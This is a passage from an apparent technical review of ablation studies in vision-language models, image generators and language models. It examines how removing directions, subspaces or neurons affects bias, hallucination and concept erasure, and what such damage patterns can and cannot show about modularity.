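Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of directions for the retrieval task in the ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

| Directions removed | Right photograph ranked first | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.2% | 0.188 |
| 1 | 57.1% | 0.161 |
| 3 | 57.0% | 0.153 |
| 5 | 57.0% | 0.118 |
| 7 | 55.5% | 0.117 |
| 10 | 55.3% | 0.117 |

They consider removing five directions the best balance. The evidence that removing more harms retrieval is fairly good, because the 1.5-point drop between five and seven directions is well above the standard deviation between runs, about 0.6 points. The evidence that removing fewer leaves more bias is weaker, because the standard deviation of the skew across ten runs is about 0.09, more than twice the difference between removing three directions and five.

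In the probe experiment, removing ten gender directions left race and age almost untouched, so removing the later directions seemed harmless. The retrieval results suggest that these directions carry other content that helps match photographs with captions. The two experiments used different versions of CLIP, but the comparison shows that a removal table doesn't include spillover onto categories that nobody tested.

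### Removing a hallucination subspace

A VLM hallucinates an object when it describes something that isn't in the image, such as a dining table behind a chair. In *Nullu*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the directions responsible. They gave the model each image with two descriptions, one accurate and one that a language model had altered by adding plausible objects that weren't in the image. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens for each description, subtracted one average from the other, and computed the leading principal components of the differences without centring them first.

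They then edited the model's weights instead of its activations, projecting the subspace out of only the feed-forward output matrices in the upper half of the language model. The attention blocks and the lower layers can still add a component in the subspace to the activations, so the edit is weaker than a full ablation.

It reduced hallucinations in all three models tested. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 20.4% to 15.2% in LLaVA-1.5, from 32.4% to 21.4% in MiniGPT-4 and from 22.9% to 15.6% in mPLUG-Owl2. In LLaVA-1.5, the result depended strongly on the number of directions removed. Removing two lowered the share only to 20.2%, and removing eight lowered it to 17.8%, a smaller improvement than removing four.

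To find out what the subspace contained, the researchers looked for the words whose output vectors aligned best with its directions. In LLaVA-1.5, many were spatial, such as "left", "right", "nearby", "background" and "position". The researchers interpret these words as reflecting the language model's tendency to add more objects to a scene, whether or not they are visible. But if the directions also carried information about where objects are, removing them should make the model worse at questions about position.

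MME, a benchmark with two yes-or-no questions about each image, provides a test. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly. The maximum is 200, and random guessing scores about 75. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's scores before and after the edit, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Question type | Before | After | Change |
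|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of an object | 181.7 ± 2.4 | 190.0 ± 4.1 | +8.3 |
| Count | 118.3 ± 12.5 | 121.1 ± 7.7 | +2.8 |
| Position | 104.4 ± 10.4 | 105.6 ± 8.2 | +1.1 |
| Colour | 152.8 ± 5.7 | 156.7 ± 9.8 | +3.9 |
| Reading text | 75.8 ± 5.9 | 121.7 ± 8.3 | +45.8 |

No average score fell, including on the benchmark's nine other tasks, such as recognising landmarks and translating text. Position, count and colour scores changed by less than their standard deviations, so we can say only that the edit did them no clear harm. The prediction that position scores would fall therefore failed, although the large spread could hide a moderate loss.

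Text reading accounts for over half of the total gain on the ten perception tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that the edit weakened language habits that had interfered with this task. But the intact model scored no better than guessing, so it may have strongly preferred one answer, and removing that preference could reveal a reading ability it already had. Code reasoning, which also started near the guessing level, had the next largest gain, from 71.7 to 92.5. The removed component may have reduced the margin on these tasks by pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

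The losses appear on a different benchmark, POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the image. Half the questions are about objects that are present and half are about absent ones. Yang and colleagues report accuracy and recall, from which we can calculate how often each model answered each kind of question correctly. The table covers the version in which absent objects are chosen at random.

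| Model | Present objects: before | After | Absent objects: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.4% | 87.1% | 88.5% | 91.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 97.1% | 78.5% | 31.5% | 75.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 74.6% | 76.1% |

MiniGPT-4's overall accuracy rose from 64.3% to 77.2%, but it also began to answer "no" when asked about roughly a fifth of the objects that were present. Most of this change looks like a shift away from answering "yes". LLaVA-1.5 showed a similar but much smaller shift, while mPLUG-Owl2 improved on questions about both present and absent objects. MiniGPT-4's shift did not appear in free descriptions. In a caption-based test, the share of present objects it mentioned stayed at about 46%.

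Yang and colleagues offer a further comparison, but it is weak evidence that the subspace represents hallucination. They compared activations in the original and edited models on 100 images where the edit had fixed an error, and found that the differences had components in the subspace about ten times larger than those of random vectors. The edit works by changing activations within that subspace, so it should produce large differences there whatever the subspace represents.

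### Adapting the subspace to each input

Nullu applies one edit to every image. Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Editing*, argue that this cannot suit all hallucinations, because inventing an object, giving it the wrong colour and putting it in the wrong place involve directions that only partly overlap. A single subspace would remove too much from some inputs and too little from others. Their method learns several subspaces and weights them for each input:

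1. Collect differences between activations for true and false descriptions, as in Nullu, but include false attributes and relations as well as false objects.
2. Average the differences over layers and sort them into clusters.
3. Compute a low-rank subspace from each cluster.
4. For a new image, run the model once normally and once with 70% of the important image regions masked.
5. Measure how far the masking moves the activations within each subspace, and give the subspaces with larger movements more weight.
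6. Subtract the weighted sum of the activation's components in all the subspaces.

Step 4 assumes that a model relies on learned tendencies when the image is masked. The subspace in which the activation changes most should then correspond to the type of error the input is likely to cause. Unlike Nullu, the method edits activations while the model runs, and it needs an extra forward pass on the masked image.

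The weights add up to 1, so the method acts most strongly on directions that the types of hallucination share, unless one subspace receives nearly all the weight. With seven equally weighted subspaces, for example, it removes the whole component along a direction that lies in all seven, but only a seventh of the component along a direction that lies in one and is perpendicular to the other six. When the subspaces are mutually perpendicular, the method removes only part of each component, although the paper states that the edit becomes an ordinary projection in that case.

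The improvement over Nullu was small. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 15.2% to 14.6% in LLaVA-1.5, from 21.4% to 21.0% in MiniGPT-4 and from 15.6% to 15.2% in mPLUG-Owl2. In the last two models, the difference was smaller than the standard deviation. Cheraghian and colleagues tested the method only on errors about whether objects are present, so their results don't show whether it handles errors in attributes or relations better, which was the main reason for using several subspaces.

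Removing larger subspaces prevented more hallucinations but made the captions worse. With four directions per subspace in LLaVA-1.5, 14.6% of captions contained an invented object, and the BLEU score, which measures how closely the captions' wording matches human captions, was 15.6. With 64 directions, the share fell to 11.3% and the BLEU score to 12.7. The extra directions apparently contained information that the model needs for accurate descriptions or normal wording.

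### Erasing objects from image generators

Studies of text-to-image generators describe damage to neighbouring concepts in more detail. Most of the removal methods in these studies change the generator's weights, by fine-tuning them or solving for new ones, instead of projecting activations. Their results therefore apply to VLM activations only by analogy.

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025, not the team that separated content from style) tested six methods of erasing concepts from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They erased one concept at a time, asked for images of many others, and used CLIP and three VLMs to check whether the requested object appeared. The table gives CLIP's results for four methods after "cup" was erased. The last column comes from a broader test with many different erasures and gives the average for all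 concepts that should have survived.

| Method | Cup | Wine glass | Average of surviving concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 9.9% | 47.4% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 8.2% | 45.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 9.6% | 43.3% | 55.5% |
| SPM | 9.6% | 41.5% | 53.3% |

Erasing "cup" cut the recognition rate for wine glasses roughly in half. Wine glasses lost 11 to 19 points more than the average surviving concept, which lost 25 to 39 points. This suggests that more than half of the damage to wine glasses was general rather than due to their similarity to cups, although the comparison is rough because the average includes other erasures. However, the study did find that concepts were damaged more when their CLIP text embeddings were more similar to that of the erased concept.

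Erasing a broad concept also failed to remove some specific examples of it. After the methods erased "vehicle", requests for vehicles such as cars and buses still produced recognisable vehicles 92 to 95% of the time, compared with 96% before. Erasing "bird" stopped the generator from drawing "a bird" but not "a red bird". If the edits removed visual concepts, erasing "vehicle" should have affected cars more than erasing "cup" affected wine glasses. The edits may instead act mainly on how the generator responds to particular words and phrases.

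Erasing an object can also make its attributes appear more often on other objects, which would not show up in a test of whether each object is present. Saha and colleagues prompted for two objects and gave an attribute to the erased one, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant" when the couch had been erased. The other object had the attribute in 35% of the intact generator's images and in 52% to 61% after erasure, depending on the method.

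### Which neighbours suffer

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of neighbour: look-alikes, artists with similar styles, related members of a larger class, and pairs of words that often occur together. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the neighbour in the generated images.

| Example (erased, tested) | Intact | Receler | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
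|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes (cat, tiger) | 85.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| Artists (Van Gogh, Cézanne) | 69.0% | 22.8% | 49.2% | 27.4% |
| Related kinds (goldfish, guppy) | 92.1% | 36.7% | 66.9% | 60.1% |
| Word pairs (sun, moon) | 88.5% | 57.5% | 70.7% | 64.6% |

Word pairs lost about as much as look-alikes with MACE and more than look-alikes with the other two methods, so resemblance between the objects can't be the only cause. The generator works from text, so erasing one word of a familiar pair may also disturb the other. The loss also depended on the method. Related kinds lost 55 points with Receler, more than twice as many as with MACE.

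UCE did far less damage, with the score for look-alikes falling only from 85.0% to 82.7%. But it also erased less, since CLIP still recognised the target in 41.8% of images in that group, compared with 8 to 16% for the three methods in the table. A fair comparison would require adjusting each method's strength until all of them erased the target equally well.

Some methods let the user list concepts to preserve. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat", adding unrelated concepts like "house" and "boat" to this list did not prevent visible flaws in images of similar animals. Adding similar animals like tigers and panthers helped, though the images were still worse than the original generator's. But as they added more of these animals, cats began to reappear. Directions shared by cats and tigers would produce this trade-off, because preserving them for tigers also preserves part of what the generator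 uses to draw a cat.

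## What damage patterns say about modularity

Removing part of a model can damage some abilities and spare others. This pattern may be evidence that the model consists of modules, parts that each serve one function and can fail separately. Neuropsychologists have long inferred modules from such patterns in patients with brain damage and disagreed about when the evidence supports the inference. In neural networks, the answer depends partly on whether researchers look for modules among single units or among subspaces.

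### Word-selective units and simulated dyslexia

The visual word form area is a small region of the human brain that specialises in recognising written words. It is often less active in people with dyslexia. Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, looked for an equivalent in the generative model Qwen2-VL-72B. They adapted a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the region in brain scans:

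1. Show the model pictures of words, scrambled words, faces and objects, and record each unit's response.
2. For each unit, subtract the average response to the other pictures from the average response to words, and divide by a measure of how much the responses vary. The result is a t-statistic.
3. Rank the units by this statistic and set the top k% to zero.
4. Increase k until accuracy on a reading test falls below 65%.

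In the reading test, the model classifies a string of letters as a real word, such as "animal", or an invented one, such as "ablood". Its score fell below the threshold of 65%, which is one standard deviation below the human average, when the researchers had ablated 6.89% of the units in the feed-forward layers of its language decoder.

They then tested the model on new words, on visual puzzles from an intelligence test, and on choosing which of two pictures matches a typed sentence. As a control, they ablated the same number of random units in the same layers. The table gives the change in normalised accuracy.

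| Test | Word-selective units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Real or invented word | −32% | −21% |
| Visual puzzles | No significant change | −21% |
| Matching sentences to pictures | +10% | −13% |

The researchers kept ablating units until reading failed, so the drop in reading was expected. The survival of the other two abilities is the informative result. The evidence that puzzle-solving survived is weak, though, because the test has only 12 puzzles and one extra mistake lowers the score by more than eight percentage points. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 samples of localizer pictures, which varied the ablated units but not the puzzles. They also chose the feed-forward layers after trying several parts of the model. Ablations in the vision encoder, the module that connects it to the language decoder, and the decoder's attention layers did not selectively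 impair reading.

A single dissociation can usually be explained by one ability being more fragile, but here the random control is evidence against that. If both tests depended on one resource, and the two ablations differed only in how much of it they destroyed, the ablation that did more damage to reading would also do more damage to the puzzles. But ablating word-selective units hurt reading more than ablating random units did, and hurt the puzzles less. The two abilities must therefore depend on at least partly different things, although the study did not find any units whose removal impairs the puzzles and spares reading.

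Some of the lost accuracy may come from trouble answering rather than trouble reading. The ablated model's replies were sometimes empty, nonsensical or noncommittal. It still answered the other two tests normally, so it had not lost its general ability to answer.

Honarmand and colleagues describe the deficit as phonological, meaning that it concerns the sounds of words. The model's accuracy fell by 8% on items that are confusing because of how they sound, such as "beaf". On items with swapped letters, such as "golve", the change narrowly missed statistical significance. Dyslexic people were worse on both kinds of item, by 9% and 6%. Luke and colleagues (2023), who collected the human data, reached the opposite conclusion, writing in their title that dyslexics have "an orthographic, not a phonological deficit" on this task.

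The comparison with brain activity is also limited. Word-selective units predicted activity in the visual word form area better than random units did only in sets of up to about 1.25% of the model's units, and the ablation removed more than five times that share.

### Neurons on which everything depends

An ablation can also cause severe damage without revealing a module. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ranked the neurons in two VLMs by importance and set them to zero in that order until the output collapsed. LLaVA-1.5-7B collapsed after they ablated four neurons, all outputs of the language model's feed-forward layers, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of 32. The same four caused collapse for all ten kinds of object in the test images. Perplexity, which is 1 for perfect prediction and higher for worse prediction,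 rose from between 2 and 3.3 to over 10,000. Ablating the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect.

InstructBLIP, the other model, was much more robust. Collapse took between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons, depending on the object, so not all VLMs depend so heavily on a handful of neurons.

By contrast, when Lu and colleagues ablated 17 to 30% of the neurons in LLaVA's vision encoder, the model's descriptions matched the images no better than chance, but perplexity rose at most about fourfold. They interpret this as a loss of visual grounding that leaves the ability to produce language intact. The dissociation is only one-way, since the language ablation also ruined image descriptions, as we would expect if describing a picture requires fluent language.

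The four neurons in LLaVA probably do not form a language module. Lu and colleagues ranked the model's neurons only by activation size, which favours neurons that are very active whatever the input. Such a neuron may carry little information and instead supply a large constant that later layers need to work properly. Setting the four neurons to their average values instead of zero would test this. If the model kept working, it would depend on the constant, not on information these neurons encode about the input.

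Units that respond strongly to every picture might also explain why random ablation did so much damage in the dyslexia study. The localizer does not select them because they have no preference for words, but a random draw of 6.89% of units has about a 1 in 15 chance of including any given one. A better control would draw random units whose average activity matches that of the word-selective units.

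### Four domains in six language models

The broadest evidence for modules among units comes from text-only language models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. The tasks cover four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people.

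Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, the researchers multiplied the difference in its activation between the two problems by the gradient, which measures how strongly the model's preference between the answers depends on that neuron. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the change and influences the answer. They kept the top 0.1% for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

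They then ablated one task's neurons while the model worked on a different task. They set each neuron to the value it would have had on the other problem in the pair, rather than to zero. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.46 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
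| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Ablating neurons from the other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.38 points, so language and reasoning show a double dissociation. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker because the difference between the loss in social reasoning and the loss in other domains was not statistically significant.

"Language" has a narrow meaning here. Five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, as in choosing between "the actress stands" and "the actresses stand". The neurons that matter for one of these tasks could easily matter for the others, but there is little reason for them to matter for arithmetic. Solving the reasoning problems also required processing their wording, and ablating the language neurons barely affected the models' answers, so these neurons cannot be everything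 the models need for understanding language.

The ablation method accounts for much of the contrast. Giving a neuron its value from the other problem removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues compared this method with setting each neuron to its average. Using the average reduced the loss on other language tasks from 19.6 to 6.2 points and the loss within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8, while the loss in other domains stayed small, at 0.4 and 0.6. The models evidently have other ways to solve most of these problems when the neurons are merely uninformative.

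The researchers also measured how many neurons the tasks share. Two tasks from the same domain shared roughly 23% of their top neurons, compared with 6% for tasks from different domains. Two random sets of this size would share about 0.1%, but that baseline is too low because the important neurons are concentrated in the middle and late layers. The domains share neurons to different degrees, with no sharp boundary between them.

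As a check, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, an older model that does no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. The three kinds of reasoning no longer formed separate groups, which suggests that the groups in the larger models reflect actual reasoning and not just vocabulary. But language remained separate from everything else. This division, the sharpest in the table, can therefore appear without a working system for reasoning, and may partly reflect how grammatical tasks differ from the rest.

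### From units to subspaces

A model can fail every test for specialised units and still have separate subspaces for separate functions. Saha and colleagues, who separated content from style, arrange the three kinds of map they tried in a hierarchy. Two functions show unit-level modularity if reordering the units separates them, orthogonal modularity if a rotation does, and linear modularity if an invertible map with limited stretching does. Each level includes the one before it, because reordering units is a kind of rotation and a rotation is a kind of invertible map.

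To measure separation, they remove each function's subspace in turn and calculate a double dissociation index:

DDI = max( min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0 )

S₁ and S₂ are the accuracy losses on the function whose subspace is removed, and C₁ and C₂ are the collateral losses on the other function. The index is positive only if the smaller of S₁ and S₂ exceeds the larger of C₁ and C₂.

One experiment shows how the index works. Ten recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a cue indicating which of the two to judge. The table gives average accuracy after removing the subspaces found with an invertible map.

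| Subspace removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual (everything else) | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the larger collateral loss is 3.6 points. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or 0.28. It could hardly exceed 0.37 here, since guessing gives 50% accuracy. The researchers found no assignment of units and no rotation that gave an index much above zero in these networks.

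Removing the residual lowered both accuracies by about 15 points. So motion and colour judgements have largely separate subspaces, but both also depend on something outside those subspaces, which the two kinds of judgement may share.

In their main experiment, Saha and colleagues used networks that had learned 11 tasks, and compared two tasks with no obvious steps in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the softplus activation function, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1.

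| Level | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, many units varied during only one of the tasks, which made units good candidates for modules. In the tanh network, most units took part in both tasks, and ablating the most specialised ones harmed the other task at least as much as the intended one. Searching for a better assignment of units raised the index only to 0.08, but a rotation revealed a clear double dissociation. The ablations contradict earlier researchers, who had concluded from the behaviour of its units that this kind of network has no modular structure.

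Scores can be expected to rise from level to level, because a larger family of maps always contains a solution at least as good. The training procedure also makes this order more likely, since it starts each invertible map from the rotation already found and keeps the version with the best approximate score. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative than the fact that scores tend to rise. In the tanh network, going from units to rotations raised the score by 0.37, and allowing uneven stretching added only 0.10.

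### Retrieval is not behaviour

Saha and colleagues tested whether content and style occupy separate subspaces in vision models. Their 10,000 test images showed 100 scenes, each rendered in 100 artistic styles. For each image, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in the style subspace and counted how many had the same style, then did the same in the content subspace. Style selectivity is the average count in the style subspace divided by the average count in the content subspace, so a value of 1 means the style subspace is no better than the content subspace at finding images in the same style. Content selectivity is the corresponding ratio for scenes.

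These are the results for Swin-Base, a model that classifies images:

| Map | Style selectivity | Content selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation of units | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Units alone barely separate the two kinds of information, but an invertible map separates them well. Several other model families showed the same progression, but the ResNets, an older type of image classifier, did not. Their style selectivity stayed between about 1.1 and 1.3 even with an invertible map.

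Because these results come from retrieval rather than the model's behaviour after an ablation, they show where information about content and style is available, but not whether the model uses it separately. The motion and colour networks illustrate how much availability and use can differ. A linear regression found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion evidence (R² = 0.77) and another that predicted the strength of the colour evidence (R² = 0.76). Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

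Saha and colleagues suggest a feasible behavioural test, which is to project out the content subspace and check whether the model can still judge textures but no longer recognise objects. The reverse ablation would complete the double dissociation. Until someone runs both, the vision result supports a claim about how Swin-Base stores information but only suggests how it computes.

### Does a flexible map create the modules it finds?

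A sufficiently flexible map could separate almost any two functions, and the limit on uneven stretching is supposed to prevent this. A map's condition number is the ratio of the most to the least that it stretches any direction, so a rotation has a condition number of 1. To make two directions at an angle θ perpendicular, a map needs a condition number of at least cot(θ/2), which is 1.7 for directions 60 degrees apart and 11 for directions 10 degrees apart.

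In tests on Swin-Base with subspaces of different sizes, some maps had condition numbers of around 10,000. Such a map can make two directions only 0.01 degrees apart perpendicular. If maps this extreme are allowed, linear modularity would mean little more than that two functions do not use exactly the same directions. Saha and colleagues report that the separation also appeared across a wide range of condition numbers, so it does not depend on the extreme maps.

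They ran several controls on the recurrent networks:

| Condition | Index |
|---|---|
| Motion and colour, learned map | 0.261 |
| Motion and colour, random maps with the same stretching | 0.0009 |
| Motion and colour, maps learned from shuffled answers | 0.010 |
| Unrelated tasks, tanh network | 0.472 |
| Same comparison with and without a delay, tanh network | 0.000 |
| Same comparison with and without a distracting input, tanh network | 0.002 |

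The random maps show that stretching alone does not produce a dissociation, but they leave out the search for a good map. The test with shuffled answers includes the search, but the network never computes those answers, so there is nothing to find. The last two rows are a stricter test because the network solves both tasks in each pair, and the researchers report the best result from every subspace size and stretching limit they tried. The method still found no separation where the tasks share their main computation, which largely answers the objection for recurrent networks.

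The controls for vision are less conclusive. Shuffling the content and style labels reduced both selectivity scores to about 1, and the failure on ResNets also suggests that the method cannot impose a separation everywhere. In another control, the researchers failed to separate the exact content of images of handwritten digits from the digit's identity. Part of this failure was inevitable, because the exact content determines which digit it is, so a subspace that contains the content must also contain the identity.

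Human brain activity provides some support for the split between style and content. The style subspace better predicted activity in early areas of the visual cortex, while the content subspace better predicted activity in later areas that recognise objects. An arbitrary split would be unlikely to match this known division in the cortex.

The difference between these results and those of Han and colleagues, who found separation among single neurons, is probably due to what each team tested. Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of neurons with the most influence on the answer and compared broad domains. Saha and colleagues tried to divide much larger parts of the representation between two closely connected functions, such as the syntax and meaning of a sentence. A model can have a few specialised neurons among the most influential and mixed ones everywhere else.

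### Double dissociation without matching modules

Even a clean double dissociation does not show that a model has one module per function. In the classic counterexample, some patients with brain damage know much less about living things than about objects such as tools and furniture, while others show the reverse. The pattern suggests that the brain has separate stores of knowledge for living things and for everything else.

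Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, built a network that produced both patterns without any such stores. Of its 80 semantic units, 60 represented what things look like and 20 represented what they do or are for. In dictionary definitions of living things, readers had marked 7.7 visual descriptions for every functional one, compared with 1.4 for non-living things. In the network, a living thing therefore activated an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, while a non-living thing activated 9.4 visual and 6.7 functional units.

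These proportions determine how much of each kind of representation disappears, on average, when damage destroys half the units of one type. The table lists these losses.

| Damage | Living things | Non-living things |
|---|---|---|
| Half the visual units | 44% | 29% |
| Half the functional units | 6% | 21% |

When Farah and McClelland damaged the network's visual units, it did worse on living things, and when they damaged the functional units, it did worse on non-living things. This is a double dissociation between two categories that share every type of unit and differ only in how much they rely on each. Damage to visual units also impaired the network's retrieval of information about the functions of living things, because these items had so few functional units that they needed support from the visual ones.

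The same could happen in a VLM. Suppose that reading text and judging spatial relations both use fine detail and position, but reading relies mostly on detail and spatial judgement mostly on position. Removing the subspace for detail would mainly damage reading, and removing the one for position would mainly damage spatial judgement. A researcher who labelled the two subspaces "reading" and "spatial relations" would find a double dissociation and could wrongly infer that each task has its own module.

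The separate parts of Farah and McClelland's network correspond to kinds of information, not to categories. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) goes further, using a network that reads words aloud by way of their meaning. Connections from letters to semantic units produce a rough version of a word's meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" units then moves it towards the nearest learned meaning. Concrete words such as "chair" have many more semantic features than abstract ones, so they benefit more from the loop. Damage to the connections from letters to semantic units impaired the reading of abstract words more, while severe damage to the loop impaired concrete words more. Both parts contribute to reading every word, so neither is dedicated to one type of word.

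Plaut also examined many random lesions of equal size at the same location. Their effects varied enough that two extreme cases could look like a double dissociation, even though the damage was the same kind. Anyone who searches a large table of ablations for a striking pair of results runs the same risk unless they repeat both ablations on new questions.

### The reply from defenders of the inference

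One answer from defenders of the traditional inference is that small networks exaggerate the problem. Bullinaria and Chater (1995), in *Connectionist Modelling*, damaged networks that had learned both regular mappings and exceptions to them. They found apparent double dissociations in small networks, where a few units can matter a lot. In larger networks that spread the processing over many units, they found only single dissociations, with the regular mappings surviving better. This is reassuring for models with thousands of units per layer, but the neurons that caused LLaVA's collapse show that a large model can still depend on a few units.

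Coltheart and Davies (2003), in *Inference and Explanation in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, argue that a double dissociation was always meant as evidence that a modular theory can explain, not as proof that modules exist. In their view, the theory should stand until somebody offers a better explanation of the same data, and it isn't enough to show that a non-modular system could in principle behave the same way.

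This reply has some force, but rival explanations are easier to test in a neural network than in a patient. If a researcher suspects that reading and spatial judgements differ only in their reliance on fine detail, they can test this by learning a subspace for detail from images unrelated to either task, removing it, and checking whether the same losses appear.

Defenders also dispute whether the counterexamples fit the patients. If damage to visual knowledge causes the problem with living things, patients with this problem should know more about what animals do than about what animals look like. Caramazza and Shelton (1998), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain*, described a patient who had trouble with animals but whose knowledge was equally impaired in both respects. She did not have the same trouble with other categories, including other living things such as fruit and vegetables.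 They concluded that the brain has specialised systems for a few categories that mattered in evolution.

If removing a subspace from a VLM damages a resource that several categories share, every category that needs the resource should suffer in proportion to how much it needs it, whereas if the subspace is a module for one category, closely related categories should be unaffected. Researchers who remove a subspace for animals should therefore also test plants and other objects that require fine visual detail. If performance on these is unaffected, a general loss of detail can't explain the damage to animals.

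A genuine double dissociation shows only that two functions do not depend on all the same parts to the same degree. We cannot infer from it how many parts there are or what each one does, and the names of the tasks are not a reliable guide to either.

### Modularity as a matter of degree

Most ablations impair performance on both categories, but on one more than the other. In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice distinguished a classical dissociation, in which performance on one task stays normal, from weaker forms in which both tasks suffer but one suffers more. Whether a model counts as modular can depend on which form the researcher requires.

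In the invented table for reading, counting and spatial relations, only reading and counting show a double dissociation by the strict standard, but all three pairs show some separation by the index. Reading and counting have an index of 0.33, because the smaller intended loss (35 points) exceeds the larger collateral loss (2 points) by 33 points. The other two pairs have nearly equal indexes, 0.16 for reading and spatial relations and 0.15 for counting and spatial relations.

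Despite that similarity, nearly all the spillover between reading and spatial relations goes one way. Removing the spatial subspace lowers reading by 14 points, while removing the reading subspace lowers spatial relations by only 2. The spillover between counting and spatial relations is 15 points in one direction and 12 in the other. The index uses only the larger collateral loss, so it can't distinguish one-way dependence from mutual dependence. It can be zero even when one of the two ablations is perfectly selective, as long as the other is not.

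A yes-or-no definition of a module cannot describe one-way dependence. Suppose removing capability B's subspace impairs capability A, but removing A's subspace does not impair B. Whether the two seem separate then depends on which ablation we look at. Unequal reliance on a shared direction can also produce this asymmetry, so splitting each subspace into shared and private parts would be more informative than calling either one a module.

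The amount removed matters as well. Han and colleagues ablated different shares of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B and averaged the results over the four domains:

| Share of neurons ablated | Loss within the domain | Loss in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

From the smallest ablation to the largest, the loss within the domain roughly tripled, while the loss in other domains grew 14-fold. If the domains were strict modules, and the added neurons belonged to the domain, the third column would stay near zero. The same network therefore looks highly modular or only mildly so, depending on how many neurons the researcher removes. Subspaces behave similarly. Removing five directions from CLIP separated race from age, but removing ten did not.

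Collateral losses in two models are comparable only if the ablations do equal damage to their targets. If removing a counting subspace lowers counting accuracy by 10 points in one model and 40 in another, a smaller collateral loss in the first is weak evidence about its organisation. Researchers can instead increase the strength or rank of each ablation in steps and plot the collateral loss against the intended loss. Each pair of categories gives two curves, one for each category ablated while the other is measured. Both curves would be flat if the categories had fully separate subspaces, one would be flat and the other would rise if the dependence were one-way, and both would rise from the start if the categories shared a subspace.
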